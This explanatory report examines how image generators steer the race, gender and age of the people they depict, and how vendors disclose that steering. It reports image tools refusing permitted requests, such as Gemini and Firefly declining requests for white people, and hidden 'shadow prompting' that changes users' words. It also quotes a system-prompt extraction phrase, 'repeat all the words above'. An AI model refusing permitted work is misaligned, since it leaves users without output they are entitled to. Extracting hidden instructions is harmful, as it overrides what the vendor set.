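The Wikipedia result probably overstates how well the method would work in a product. The researchers used the same kind of search to write the answer key and to help the image model, so mistakes in the retrieved passages could raise the score. Every prompt also named a real event, whereas a product would have to recognise which requests were historical and keep varying the people in the others. DoFaiR has no ordinary prompts such as "a doctor", so it does not test whether a system can do both.

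### Testing for too little and too much diversity

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a benchmark of 60 short prompts that covers both problems. Twenty prompts, such as "CEO" and "farmer", leave gender and race open. Another twenty, such as "nun" and "pope", imply a gender, and the last twenty, such as "Viking" and "Maasai person", imply a race. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each prompt with nine image models, and another AI model labeled the people as male or female and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western.

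They scored the labels with two measures that are common in machine learning, and combined these into a third:

Precision = correct labels / labels that appear in the pictures

Recall = correct labels / labels that should appear

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Over-correction lowers precision, and too little diversity lowers recall. If a model draws both men and women as popes, one of the two gender labels is correct, so precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. If it draws only men as CEOs, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.67 in both cases, so it penalizes drawing female popes as much as drawing no female CEOs. This equal weighting is a value judgement, and many users would consider one error worse than the other.

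Adobe Firefly had the highest recall and the highest F1, but it was the only model that clearly tended to over-correct. This fits its earlier method of assigning skin tones without regard to the period in the prompt. DALL·E 3 came second on F1, mostly because it rarely added diversity where it did not belong. The four versions of Stable Diffusion, the two versions of FLUX and Google's Imagen 3 also rarely over-corrected, but they showed too narrow a range of people for the open prompts.

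Google used Imagen 3 when it restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Friedrich and colleagues had no earlier Gemini results to compare with Imagen 3's, so they cannot tell whether its low recall means that Google steered less after the scandal. They also do not establish whether the version they tested used the same instructions as the Gemini chatbot.

### Why context-aware rewriting did better

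Friedrich and colleagues also tried three ways to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5. The simplest pushed each picture towards a random gender and race, whatever the prompt. This made pictures of CEOs more varied, but it also varied the gender and race of popes.

For the other two methods, a language model first completed a sentence about the prompt several times: "The face of a pope is that of a [gender] person from [race] descent." The system kept the majority answer for each attribute. One method then used these answers to guide the image model during generation, and the other wrote them into the prompt. Rewriting the prompt scored highest on precision, recall and F1, ahead of Firefly.

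The language model helped by identifying what a prompt implied and stating it in words the image model could follow. It had more knowledge of the world than the part of the image model that processes the prompt, so it could distinguish "pope", which implies a man, from "CEO", which does not. All the image models tended to do better when the prompt stated an attribute, as "firewoman" does, than when they had to infer it. An instruction to draw a man therefore prevents an unwanted change to the pope's gender and also corrects mistakes the image model might make on its own.

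These were easy tests of context, because each prompt was a noun or a short phrase with a fixed answer in the benchmark. But some of those answers are debatable, so a system could lose points for a correct image. The benchmark lists "suffragette" as implying a race, although the British movement included Sophia Duleep Singh, the daughter of an Indian maharaja. It also lists "Olympic medal winner" as implying a race, which is even harder to defend.

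### Accepting only some rewrites

A rewriter can also check its work before it sends a prompt to the image model. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) proposes to search for a new prompt p that gives a more balanced mix while staying close in meaning to the original, p₀:

minimise Σ w_G · L_fair(p; G) + λ · L_style(p)

subject to similarity(p, p₀) ≥ τ

The sum covers one or more image generators G, each with a weight w_G. L_style penalises changes such as an excess of demographic detail, and λ sets the size of that penalty. L_fair measures the distance from an even split among n groups, where π(a) is the share of group a in the pictures:

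L_fair = Σ π(a) log [n · π(a)]

The measure of imbalance is 0 for an even split and rises as the split becomes more uneven. If the user states an attribute, as in "a female nurse", the rewriter has to keep it.

The system retrieves five entries from a collection of about 1,200 facts about stereotypes and cultures, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt. GPT-4o then scores the new text for bias, inclusiveness and cultural fit. The system accepts the rewrite if it scores at least 0.75 and its similarity to the original prompt is at least 0.80. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times, and then uses the last rewrite even if it failed. The system does not generate pictures to check whether the balance has improved, and the researchers did not test whether GPT-4o's scores predict the mix of people in the pictures.

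The evaluation used 100 prompts about occupations. One of its measures is the effective number of groups, which is 1 if everyone belongs to the same group and highest if all groups are equally common.

| Generator | Races before → after (maximum 7) | Age bands before → after (maximum 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 → 3.52 | 3.25 → 4.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 → 3.28 | 3.97 → 3.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 → 3.19 | 2.24 → 3.05 |
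| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.56 → 2.82 | 3.44 → 2.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.21 → 2.63 | 1.60 → 2.29 |
| Zimage | 2.82 → 2.88 | 2.83 → 4.04 |
| SD Lightning | 3.38 → 3.92 | 3.64 → 4.77 |

Age became more varied in five of the seven generators. But racial balance got worse in all three commercial generators, which had started with the most balanced mixes. The paper also lists an eighth generator, GPT-5-image, but its results all match GPT-Image-1's exactly, which looks like a copying error.

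The gender results were also mixed. The average split within a prompt became more even for Zimage, from about 82–18 to 70–30, but less even for GPT-Image-1, from 59–41 to 63–37. The claim that the method "substantially reduces" disparities therefore holds better for open models than for the products most people use.

None of the prompts was historical, and the method would probably do little to prevent Gemini's mistakes. Its goal for any underspecified prompt is an even split. A similarity check that allows "a female doctor" as a version of "a doctor" would probably also allow "a female pope" as a version of "a pope", because the wording is similarly close. Preventing the error also requires a fact about popes, as in Wan and colleagues' remedy.

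### Is over-correction inherent in steering?

The evidence suggests that steering does not always make historical pictures less accurate, so a vendor may be able to avoid over-correction without steering less. Friedrich and colleagues' rewriting made open prompts more varied and over-corrected less than random steering did. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o showed a wider range of people than DALL·E 3 and matched known subjects more often.

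In its best-known errors, Gemini failed to use context given in the prompts. The prompts named the Founding Fathers, or a German soldier and the year 1943, and a capable language model could have inferred who those people were. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was "solvable" but would take a lot of work.

Some errors will remain as long as a system has to guess, however. Let q be the probability that the context fixes the person's race or gender, b the benefit of varying people when it does not, and c the harm of varying them when it does. Variation is worthwhile on average only if:

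(1 − q) · b > q · c, or q < b / (b + c)

If the harm of a false historical picture is nine times the benefit of a varied one, the system should vary people only when q is below 10%. A better detector reduces both kinds of error by moving q closer to 0 or 1. A vendor that keeps the same detector can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Even a good detector will make many mistakes in a popular product. People make 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools. If 1% of them show subjects with a known appearance, and 3% of those are wrong, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, that would be 900,000 wrong pictures a week, although steering would not cause all of them.

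Some prompts are harder because even a careful person would be unsure whom to draw. "A surgeon in a 1950s operating theatre" specifies a period but not a particular person, and there were a few women and Black surgeons at the time. Always drawing a white man would leave them out, while an even split would hide how thoroughly women and Black people were kept out of the profession. Ars Technica cites a similar objection to Gemini's pictures, that some of them erased the history of race and gender discrimination. Looking up the actual proportions would not settle whom the system should show in a single picture.

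A rare case can also be historically accurate but still be a poor default. The German army of 1943 included a few thousand Indian volunteers, so a picture of an Indian man in its uniform could be accurate, but a set of pictures with no white soldiers would badly misrepresent that army.

Other prompts only hint at a period. "A senator addressing the chamber in a toga" suggests ancient Rome, where all senators were men, but it could also describe a costume party or a modern staging of *Julius Caesar*. A user who asks for "a knight before battle" might want a scene from the Crusades or a character for a fantasy game, and historical facts can't settle which.

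## Whether users can override the defaults

An override is an explicit instruction meant to replace the demographic default. In the prompt, users can specify the context (a knight from the Crusades rather than a fantasy game character), name an attribute ("a Black woman doctor"), ask for a varied group or for no added variety, or ask the system to leave their prompt as written. These requests depend on different parts of the system, so a product may follow one but not another.

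### Naming an attribute

If a user asks for "a Black woman doctor", the chat model should copy "Black" and "woman" into the revised prompt, and the image model should draw both. The output checks should then treat the picture like one of any other doctor. But the chat model can drop a word or refuse the request, as Gemini did with many requests for white people in 2024. The image model can ignore a word, and a check can block the picture. Even low failure rates add up. If accepting the request, rewriting the prompt and drawing the picture each go right 95% of the time, all three go right 86% of the time (0.95³).

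OpenAI's policy is that its model should follow requests to override the defaults, but it has not published how often GPT-4o does. Dai and colleagues measured this for the drawing step in open models. They wrote three versions of each scene, such as "A person sprinting on a track field" and the same sentence with "a Black person" or "a White person". One of the two explicit versions matches a recorded stereotype and the other contradicts it. Alibaba's Qwen-Image generated three pictures for each version, and an AI judge classified each picture by which of the two attributes it showed, if either.

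| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Success when the request agrees with the stereotype | Success when the request contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | About 38% | About 38% |
| One or two | 81% | About 53% |
| All three | 97% | 54% |
| All scenes | 72% | 48% |

The gap in success between requests that agree with the default and requests that contradict it widens as the default gets stronger, but only because the agreeing requests get easier. If a model already draws every mover as a man, a request for "a man mover" can hardly fail. Contradicting requests succeeded about as often with a strong default as with a moderate one. More worryingly, where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, 31% of the pictures for requests that contradicted it showed it too, compared with 2.8% where none did. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the figure reached 48% for the strongest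 defaults.

These success rates are probably lower than most users would get. Dai and colleagues kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, and many of the attributes are harder to draw than gender or race, such as whether an army commander is "intimidating" or "kind and compassionate". In the gender category, the request that agreed with the stereotype and the one that contradicted it both succeeded from the same starting noise 53% of the time, compared with 35% in the race category. Each request on its own must have succeeded at least that often.

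A user can try again, but that doesn't always help, because failures cluster on particular prompts. When Dai and colleagues asked Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every picture they sampled. Generating more pictures may never work for prompts like this, which an average success rate doesn't reveal. If each attempt instead had an independent 54% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one correct picture 96% of the time (1 − 0.46⁴).

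Labeling errors also limit what a compliance test can show. *BiasIG*, which includes prompts such as "an African nurse", compared five AI models as labelers on 1,000 generated images. The model with the best average accuracy identified gender correctly every time but race only 74% of the time. With that labeler, an image generator that followed every request for a particular race would appear to fail about a quarter of them. Further training raised the labeler's accuracy on race to 98.6%.

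The commercial models may do better than Qwen-Image, but Dai and colleagues gave them only the neutral prompts. GPT Image 2's pictures matched the described scene 99.6% of the time and Nano Banana 2's 98.2%, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image. A model that follows descriptions this closely will probably follow a named race or gender more often too, but these figures don't measure that, because neutral prompts don't require the model to go against its default.

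### When an attribute spreads to someone else

Overriding the default for one person can unexpectedly change another person in the image, which is called attribute leakage. In OpenAI's test of DALL·E 3, described earlier, describing a guitarist as "Asian" also made the violinist beside him look Asian.

The image model may have attached "Asian" to the wrong person. Any part of the picture can use any of the vectors that encode the prompt. The prompt's grammar links "Asian" to the man, but the model has to learn to follow that link when it generates two people.

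Leakage can also happen when the model reads the sentence correctly. If musicians photographed together often share an ethnicity, the guitarist's race is evidence about the violinist's:

P(Asian violinist | Asian guitarist) > P(Asian violinist | guitarist of unstated race)

The prompt left the violinist's race open, so the model may only have applied what it learned from such photographs. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could ask for a white violinist beside an Asian guitarist. If the violinist still looked Asian, the model would have applied the guitarist's description to her. OpenAI's example doesn't include this test. It also has only a few pictures for each word and no counts, so it can't show why "African" did not spread in the same way.

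A user can reduce leakage by describing everyone in the picture, but the model then has more descriptions to match. If it draws each person correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four people in a group right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Leakage means the errors are not independent, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* describes a method for adjusting the demographics of each person in a picture separately. It finds each person's outline and applies a separate adjustment inside it, so that changing one person should not affect the others. Without the method, the model drew people in the same picture as demographically alike, whether there were two, three or four of them. Sheriffs and construction workers, for example, were consistently white men. With the method,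 groups of three and four in the published examples included several races and both genders. These examples cover only four occupations, and the method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which users of a chat app don't have.

### Asking for variety

When a user asks for "a diverse group of doctors", the chat model should give each doctor a specific description. If the user wants variety across separate pictures, the system has to change the description for each one. Wording such as "regardless of gender" is harder to test because a picture of a person of any gender satisfies it, so only a large set of pictures can show whether it had any effect.

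Researchers tested such wording before OpenAI's chat products could draw. For *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) built ENTIGEN, a set of 246 prompts about professions, objects and weddings. They added sentences about equality to some prompts and irrelevant moral advice to others. Their score for gender compares the number of men, m, and women, w, for each profession:

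Score = Σ |m − w| / Σ (m + w)

A score of 0 means an even split between men and women in every profession, and 1 means that each profession had only one gender. A split of nine men to one woman scores 0.8, as does the reverse. The table shows the scores for professions, with CLIP labeling gender.

| Words added to "a photo of a [profession]" | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
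| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "if all individuals can be a [profession] irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "if all genders can be a [profession]" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Adding the phrase "irrespective of their gender" to prompts made the pictures from all three models more balanced. But an irrelevant sentence about compassion balanced DALL·E-mini's pictures more than either sentence about gender did, so part of the change may come from adding any unusual words. Human annotators, who labeled only pictures of police officers and doctors, also found that an irrelevant sentence about honesty balanced Stable Diffusion's pictures more than the gender sentences did.

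The added words sometimes reversed the skew. Stable Diffusion generated more women than men as police officers, and DALL·E-mini generated men wearing makeup. The added words could also make the pictures worse. Annotators judged 8.5 of Stable Diffusion's nine pictures per profession to be good with the plain prompt, but only three with the "irrespective of their gender" sentence. Bansal and colleagues say that such wording may not reliably produce variety.

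All three models are now obsolete, but newer tests also find limited effects. In Wan and colleagues' tests with historical prompts, asking for racial diversity increased it in just over half of cases. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite neutral prompts to make Qwen-Image's pictures less stereotypical. For a prompt about a mover, the language model added work clothes but didn't mention gender unless they told it which stereotype to avoid, in which case it wrote "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender."

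| Prompt sent to Qwen-Image | Average stereotype score (0–5) | Pictures that matched the original scene |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.39 | 87.5% |
| Rewritten without naming the stereotype | 3.01 | 76.4% |
| Rewritten with the stereotype named | 2.60 | 80.4% |

This suggests that users should say which attribute they want to vary, since a general request for less stereotyping had a smaller effect and reduced accuracy more. But even with the better rewrites, the pictures clearly leaned towards the stereotype. The study also scored each picture separately, so it doesn't show how evenly men and women appeared across a set.

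### Asking for no added variety

Users who ask for no added variety may want everyone in a family to look related, which works best when the prompt states the relevant attribute for each person. They may instead want the system to add no demographic words at all, which leaves the people's appearance to the image model's defaults.

A developer wanted the second of these in a January 2024 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* The developer asked how to leave ethnicity out and "let the model do its thing", after requesting an image of a child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The revised prompt made Kate "Caucasian" and gave her a diverse group of friends, beginning with a Hispanic boy. The developer posted that prompt, which is good evidence that the rewriting step added these details, not the image model.

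Telling a system what to leave out can backfire, because "no Asian people" puts the word "Asian" into the prompt. A reply to a Firefly user in April 2026 warned of this effect and advised saying who should appear instead. Some systems have a separate field for negative prompts, which list what the picture should not contain. The console for Google's Imagen had one, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. A separate field keeps the unwanted words out of the main description but doesn't specify who should appear.

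### Asking for the prompt to stay as written

When a user asks for no rewriting, the chat model should pass their exact words to the image model. The user then controls the prompt's wording but not who appears in the image, so a user who dislikes the chat model's choices may instead get the narrower range of people that the image model depicts by default.

In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a member of the DALL·E 3 team suggested that users with short prompts say they needed to test very simple prompts and add "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". Users with long prompts could say that the prompt already had full detail. Detailed prompts suited DALL·E 3's training, but one user in the thread wanted simpler pictures, and the added detail made them more complex.

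A large experiment shows how well such an instruction works and the drawbacks rewriting can have. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) asked people to reproduce a target image as closely as possible. The 2024 version, *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, reported 1,891 participants and over 18,000 prompts, while the published revision reports 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts.

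The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual prompt rewriting, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. Each participant had at least ten attempts, and the researchers told nobody about the rewriting. They generated ten pictures from each prompt and used CLIP to measure how similar each picture was to the target.

When DALL·E 3 was instructed not to rewrite prompts, its average similarity was 0.0164 higher than DALL·E 2's. With the usual rewriting, it was only 0.0069 higher, so rewriting removed 58% of the advantage (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). The full advantage was small, at about 0.19 standard deviations, and rewriting reduced it by about 0.11 standard deviations.

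The instruction reduced rewriting substantially but did not stop it, so the experiment compared a lot of rewriting with a little. Stopping it completely might have helped participants more. Even researchers who could add hidden instructions couldn't make the system pass on every prompt verbatim.

Prompt rewriting did no clear harm when the goal was open-ended. In a second experiment, 1,857 people designed logos from short descriptions, and an AI judge compared the results. Logos from DALL·E 3 with rewriting scored 3.2% higher than those without it, with an interval from 5.6% lower to 12.1% higher. Asking for a person of a particular age and ethnicity is more like trying to match an image than exploring ideas for a logo, because an added detail can be wrong.

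Neither experiment isolates demographic edits. The target images came from business and marketing, graphic design and architectural photography, and the score measured the whole picture. The 58% could come from changes to colour, layout or objects, so it is not an estimate of how much harm diversity instructions do. OpenAI had already acknowledged in the DALL·E 3 system card that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning and might not match what users want.

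### What users report

Users have complained that OpenAI's steering overrides their prompts since its first version. In July 2022, a user in the forum thread *DALLE* shared results for "Mario as a real Italian man" in which the system had apparently changed the ethnicity. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes another user from that thread, whose storyboard characters changed ethnicity between pictures. The user planned to make a prompt-writing tool state ethnicity and gender every time. After DALL·E 3 launched, the post *DALL-E 3* reported that ChatGPT had rewritten a request for a Renaissance crowd to include people of Asian and African descent.

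More recent complaints about Adobe's Firefly contradict each other. In *STOP FORCING DIVERSITY INTO RESULTS*, abpositive (2025) needed particular racial groups for historical and sociological illustrations, but reported that three out of four results showed people of colour when the request was for only white people. Another user, in *DEI and woke crap* (March 2025), asked for "a male business owner" and got only young white men. In *Your Firefly AI image generator is only generating images of Asian people*, defaultgkxdz8mmrrmz complained in April 2026 that Firefly also treated requests for white people as a breach of its terms.

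In a November 2025 reply in *Feedback on Adobe Firefly image generation quality*, a user complained that Firefly put Black and Hispanic people in pictures for events in Japan and Germany's Black Forest. The user also said that Firefly often gave everyone in a picture the same ethnicity, and sometimes the same face. This could be attribute leakage, but the user didn't post the prompts.

These are individual reports, so they can't show how often overrides fail. Firefly offers several models and adjusts its defaults to the user's region, which may explain some of the contradictions. The reports are more useful for choosing what to test, and requests for a single racial group in Firefly would be a good first test.

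### Chat apps, APIs and open models

How much control a user has depends partly on how they reach the model.

| Type of access | Can the user stop rewriting? | What else can the user control? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Only by asking | The wording and any personalisation settings |
| OpenAI's conversational API | Only by asking | The choice of chat model; the user can also read the revised prompt |
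| Google's Imagen API, before its shutdown | Yes, with a setting | The rewritten prompt is visible if the original is short |
| Venice's API | Yes, rewriting is off by default | Whether to turn it on for a request |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Yes | The starting noise, the encoded prompt and the weights |

In a chat app, users can correct a picture in their next message, but they usually can't see what went wrong. Popular AI warns that a chatbot's explanation of a bad picture does not, by itself, reveal the cause. It also advises agreeing on the concept in text before generating a picture, which is sensible because it makes the user's wishes explicit.

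Developers who use OpenAI's conversational API can read the revised prompt and send a correction, but none of the listed options for its image tool turns off rewriting. Those options cover size, quality, format, compression, background, and whether to generate or edit. OpenAI recommends its simpler Image API for making a single picture from one prompt. That API involves no conversation, but this alone doesn't guarantee that the image model receives the user's exact words.

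Microsoft's version of DALL·E 3 was stricter. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, developers could read the rewritten prompts but could not disable or customise the rewriting, which was partly meant to make pictures more diverse. Microsoft retired the model in March 2026.

Developers could turn off Google's prompt rewriter, which was on by default in Imagen 4 and one version of Imagen 3, by setting "enhancePrompt" to false. Google warned that this might reduce image quality and make the picture match the prompt less closely. The API returned the rewritten text only if the original was shorter than 30 words, so developers with long prompts couldn't check what had changed. In Google's web console, users could ask for an improved prompt and edit it before generating an image, so they could keep useful detail about light or composition and delete any unwanted description of a person.

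The switch is now mostly of historical interest. Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, a guide from Google's app-development platform, told developers to move to Gemini's image models because Imagen would shut down as early as 17 August 2026. Venice makes rewriting optional from the start. Its *Prompt enhancement* tells developers to turn on rewriting for short, casual prompts and to leave it off if they already write long, careful ones.

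Open-weight models give users the most control, because they can be run without a separate prompt rewriter. Users can also fix the seed, the number that determines the starting noise, and change one word of the prompt to see its effect. Dai and colleagues could do this with Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, but for the two commercial models the seed only varied the request.

They also changed Qwen-Image's encoded prompt directly. For the mover, they encoded the request for a woman and the request for a man, subtracted the second from the first, and added the difference to the neutral prompt:

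new encoding = neutral + α · (woman version − man version)

With α set to 2, the average stereotype score across the benchmark fell from 3.39 to 1.99, a larger drop than rewriting produced. But the share of pictures that matched the scene also fell, from 87.5% to 67.5%. A stronger variant, which used longer descriptions written by a language model, reduced the stereotype score to 1.01, but only 23% of its pictures matched the scene.

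This kind of control takes technical skill and expensive hardware. Qwen-Image took about 48 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics processor. Even with this control, the model may not follow a simple request, such as the one for a woman mover.

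## What users are told, and what governments require

Users can correct a default only if they notice it and work out which part of the system caused it. Vendors hold most of the information that would help: the system prompt, the revised prompt behind each picture, and their own test results. They publish some test results in system cards and show revised prompts to some developers, but users of the ordinary apps usually see neither the system prompt nor the revised prompts.

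### Who can read the revised prompt

Developers who use OpenAI's image tool can read the revised prompt. The example in OpenAI's documentation is a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and it is unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". Revision could also specify a doctor's gender, but OpenAI gives "improved performance" as its only reason for revising prompts, and the page does not mention how the chat model describes people. For the simpler Image API, OpenAI's *Images* reference page lists the revised prompt as an optional field, so a response may not include one.

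xAI has become less open. Its older documentation, in a copy posted by the software company Apidog, told developers that a chat model would revise their prompt before the image model received it. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, last updated on 17 November 2026, covers prices, resolutions and editing but does not mention revision. Because xAI stopped returning revised prompts, the audit by Urman and colleagues covers only OpenAI and Google, and xAI's rewriter may behave differently.

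Before its shutdown, Google's Imagen API returned rewritten prompts only for short requests, according to Google Cloud. This limit mattered little for studying demographic defaults, because prompts that don't specify race, gender or age are usually short.

OpenAI did not publish the system prompt for DALL·E 3, but it was easy to extract. Conitzer and Leben report that Leben got his copy by telling the chat model to "repeat all the words above" and to include everything. They think OpenAI had not tried very hard to hide the text. A user who extracts a system prompt this way cannot be sure the copy is complete, or that the vendor will still be using it next month.

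### OpenAI's system cards from 2023 to 2026

System cards are the main place where an ordinary user could learn about steering. OpenAI's cards for its image products have become less informative about it.

| Product and date of card | Demographic defaults | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | Says early pictures showed mostly white, young women | Describes the rewriting and scores six versions of it |
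| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | Gives shares by gender, race and skin tone | Promises better post-training measures without describing the existing ones |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | No section | No description |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | No section | No description |

The two newer cards are mostly about pictures that break OpenAI's rules. For its *System Card* (2026) on ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break those rules. Its graders judged that 685 of the pictures broke them, and the safety checks caught 658 of those. OpenAI also tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The card for Images 2.5 reports results for nine policy areas, including hate, self-harm and politics. None of these tests measures the race, gender or age of the people in ordinary pictures, such as a picture of a doctor.

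OpenAI may still be steering its defaults and testing them, despite the missing sections. Each card mainly covers what is new, such as pictures realistic enough to make more convincing deepfakes, and OpenAI may regard its March 2025 results as still valid, though readers have little reason to assume they are. When Entezami and colleagues tested GPT Image 2 on software engineering topics, 93% of lone figures were men, compared with 79% in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o. The prompts were different, so the default may not have changed, but only a new test with the old prompts could show whether it has.

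Images 2.0 also introduced a "thinking" mode, which can search the web and reason about a short request before drawing, and can produce several pictures from one prompt. These abilities give the language model more opportunities to determine who appears. OpenAI has published no demographic results for the mode.

In the Images 2.5 card's short section on training data, OpenAI writes that it filters out personal information and uses classifiers to reduce harmful or explicit material. In 2022 the company showed that such filters could make women rarer in a model's pictures, but the card doesn't compare how often women appear with and without the filters.

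Outside researchers cannot always fill these gaps later, because vendors withdraw old models. *Newer Is Not Fairer* ran a small test of gpt-image-1, but OpenAI shut that model down on 23 October 2026, so nobody outside the company can now repeat the test with more prompts. Unless researchers have already collected enough pictures from a model before it is withdrawn, the vendor's own results may become the only record.

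### Shadow prompting

Shortly after DALL·E 3 appeared, Salvaggio (2023) named the hidden rewriting of users' prompts "shadow prompting" in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*. The term comes from "shadow banning", in which a social media platform lets people post but hides their posts from others. With shadow prompting, the user's request seems to go through, but the image model receives different words.

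The term covers more than race and gender. Salvaggio's examples include replacing Kim Jong Un's name with "world leader" and a living artist's name with a general description of the style. Some of these changes are useful, and Salvaggio accepts that they can make political disinformation harder to produce. The objection is that users do not know when a change has happened, so they cannot tell whether a result comes from a limit of the model or a decision by the company.

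The practice continues in a new form in Images 2.0. OpenAI trained its thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. In tests designed to provoke violations, 6.7% of the pictures this mode generated broke the rules before any checks, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. OpenAI does not say in the card whether the user learns that the request has changed.

Salvaggio adapts three recommendations that Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, made about shadow banning. The recommendations are that companies disclose what they do and when, use hidden methods sparingly, and give independent researchers the access they need to study the effects.

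### The case for disclosure

Disclosure most immediately helps the user. A developer who can read the revised prompt can see which ethnicity the rewriter added, then specify the one they want or ask the chat model to leave it out. Someone using the app has to guess what was added. Tracing a change is harder when a company builds a product on another company's model, because it can add hidden instructions of its own. A newspaper that uses such a product to illustrate articles may not know which company changed its request.

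Disclosure also makes outside audits more informative. In late 2022, Salvaggio found that DALL·E 2 accepted the prompt "men kissing men" but rejected "women kissing women". He inferred that OpenAI was blocking prompts likely to produce pornography, since so many training pictures of women were sexual. His explanation is reasonable, but a published rule would have confirmed or refuted it. Urman and colleagues could trace stereotypes to the rewriter only because OpenAI and Google returned the revised prompts.

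Conitzer and Leben add that other people can find shortcomings in instructions they can read. For example, anyone who read OpenAI's old list of descents could see that it counted white people twice. An auditor who saw only the pictures would have needed many of them to notice the effect, and might never have guessed the cause.

They also think openness could influence other companies, because vendors that can see one another's safeguards may be less tempted to drop their own for fear of falling behind. This argument depends on the published text being complete. A company could publish a few reassuring instructions and keep the rest private, and its competitors could not easily tell.

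### The case against disclosure

People who know a rule can try to get around it. Salvaggio acknowledges that shadow prompting makes this harder, because users who do not know that the system changes their words cannot adjust to it. Conitzer and Leben accept that publishing a system's instructions about criminal plans could help people evade the instructions, and conclude that the right level of openness may depend on the content.

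Vendors have much less reason to keep instructions about race, gender and age secret than instructions about weapons or sexual material. OpenAI already says that users may override its defaults, so a user who gets around a diversity instruction gets something the company allows. A vendor could publish its demographic instructions and withhold the others.

A more practical objection to showing revised prompts is that they can be long, and few people who type "a doctor" want to read a paragraph before they see a picture. A button that reveals the text, which the system already generates, would solve most of this problem. A harder problem is that the revised prompt may give users a false sense of control, because the image may not reflect all of it.

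Vendors also have commercial reasons for secrecy. These are weak for system prompts that users can extract with one sentence, but stronger for revised prompts, because a competitor could collect thousands of requests and revisions and train its own rewriter on them. This might explain why a company would stop returning revised prompts, but xAI gives no reason in its overview. Vendors have more reason still to keep the details of preference training secret, such as the reward model and the instructions to raters, because these cost even more to develop.

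None of this prevents a vendor from publishing the shares of men and women in its pictures, but doing so is awkward because any published figure invites criticism. A vendor that aims for 14% Black doctors will hear from people who think the figure should be 6% and from others who think it should be 20%. A vendor that publishes nothing avoids that argument, but its users have to discover the default themselves.

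### Why a published system prompt is not enough

A system prompt contains instructions to the chat model. It doesn't show how post-training changed the image model's weights, so a vendor can publish the full prompt and still conceal how it steers the image model's depictions of people.

Two image generators can have identical published system prompts and still depict women at different rates. Suppose two vendors start with the same image model, which draws women as 30% of doctors. Both publish the instruction "Expand the request into a detailed description", and neither system adds gender when it rewrites a user's request. The first vendor leaves the image model alone. The second trains it on raters' preferences, with a reward that is 2β higher for pictures of women than for pictures of men, where β is the strength of the training penalty for moving away from the original model. By the formula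 for preference training, women's share of the second vendor's doctors rises to 76%.

Publishing the weights would help only partly. Nobody can find a preference for women by inspecting billions of numbers, but outsiders could run the model without the rewriter and measure the 76%. To tell whether it came from the training pictures, the filters or the raters, they would also need a copy of the model from before the preference training.

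A vendor could answer this without releasing either copy by reporting who appears in images generated from the same prompts before and after each stage. OpenAI has published similar comparisons for its data filters and for DALL·E 3's prompt rewriter, but not for preference training.

Instructions can also mislead readers about the stages they do govern. For example, ChatGPT probably never produced the mix of people that its "equal probability" rule of late 2023 literally described. Tests are therefore needed to find out what users get, because a published system prompt shows only what the vendor asked for.

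### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has taken the most direct interest in demographic steering. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that sets conditions for the AI that federal agencies buy. It does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else.

Image generators were a large part of the stated reason for the order. Its definition of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) in AI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Two of its three examples are about images. One describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, which matches the complaints about Gemini. The other describes a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for people of other races.

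The order's requirements, however, apply to large language models, defined as models that generate "natural-language responses". Agencies may buy only those developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and admit uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

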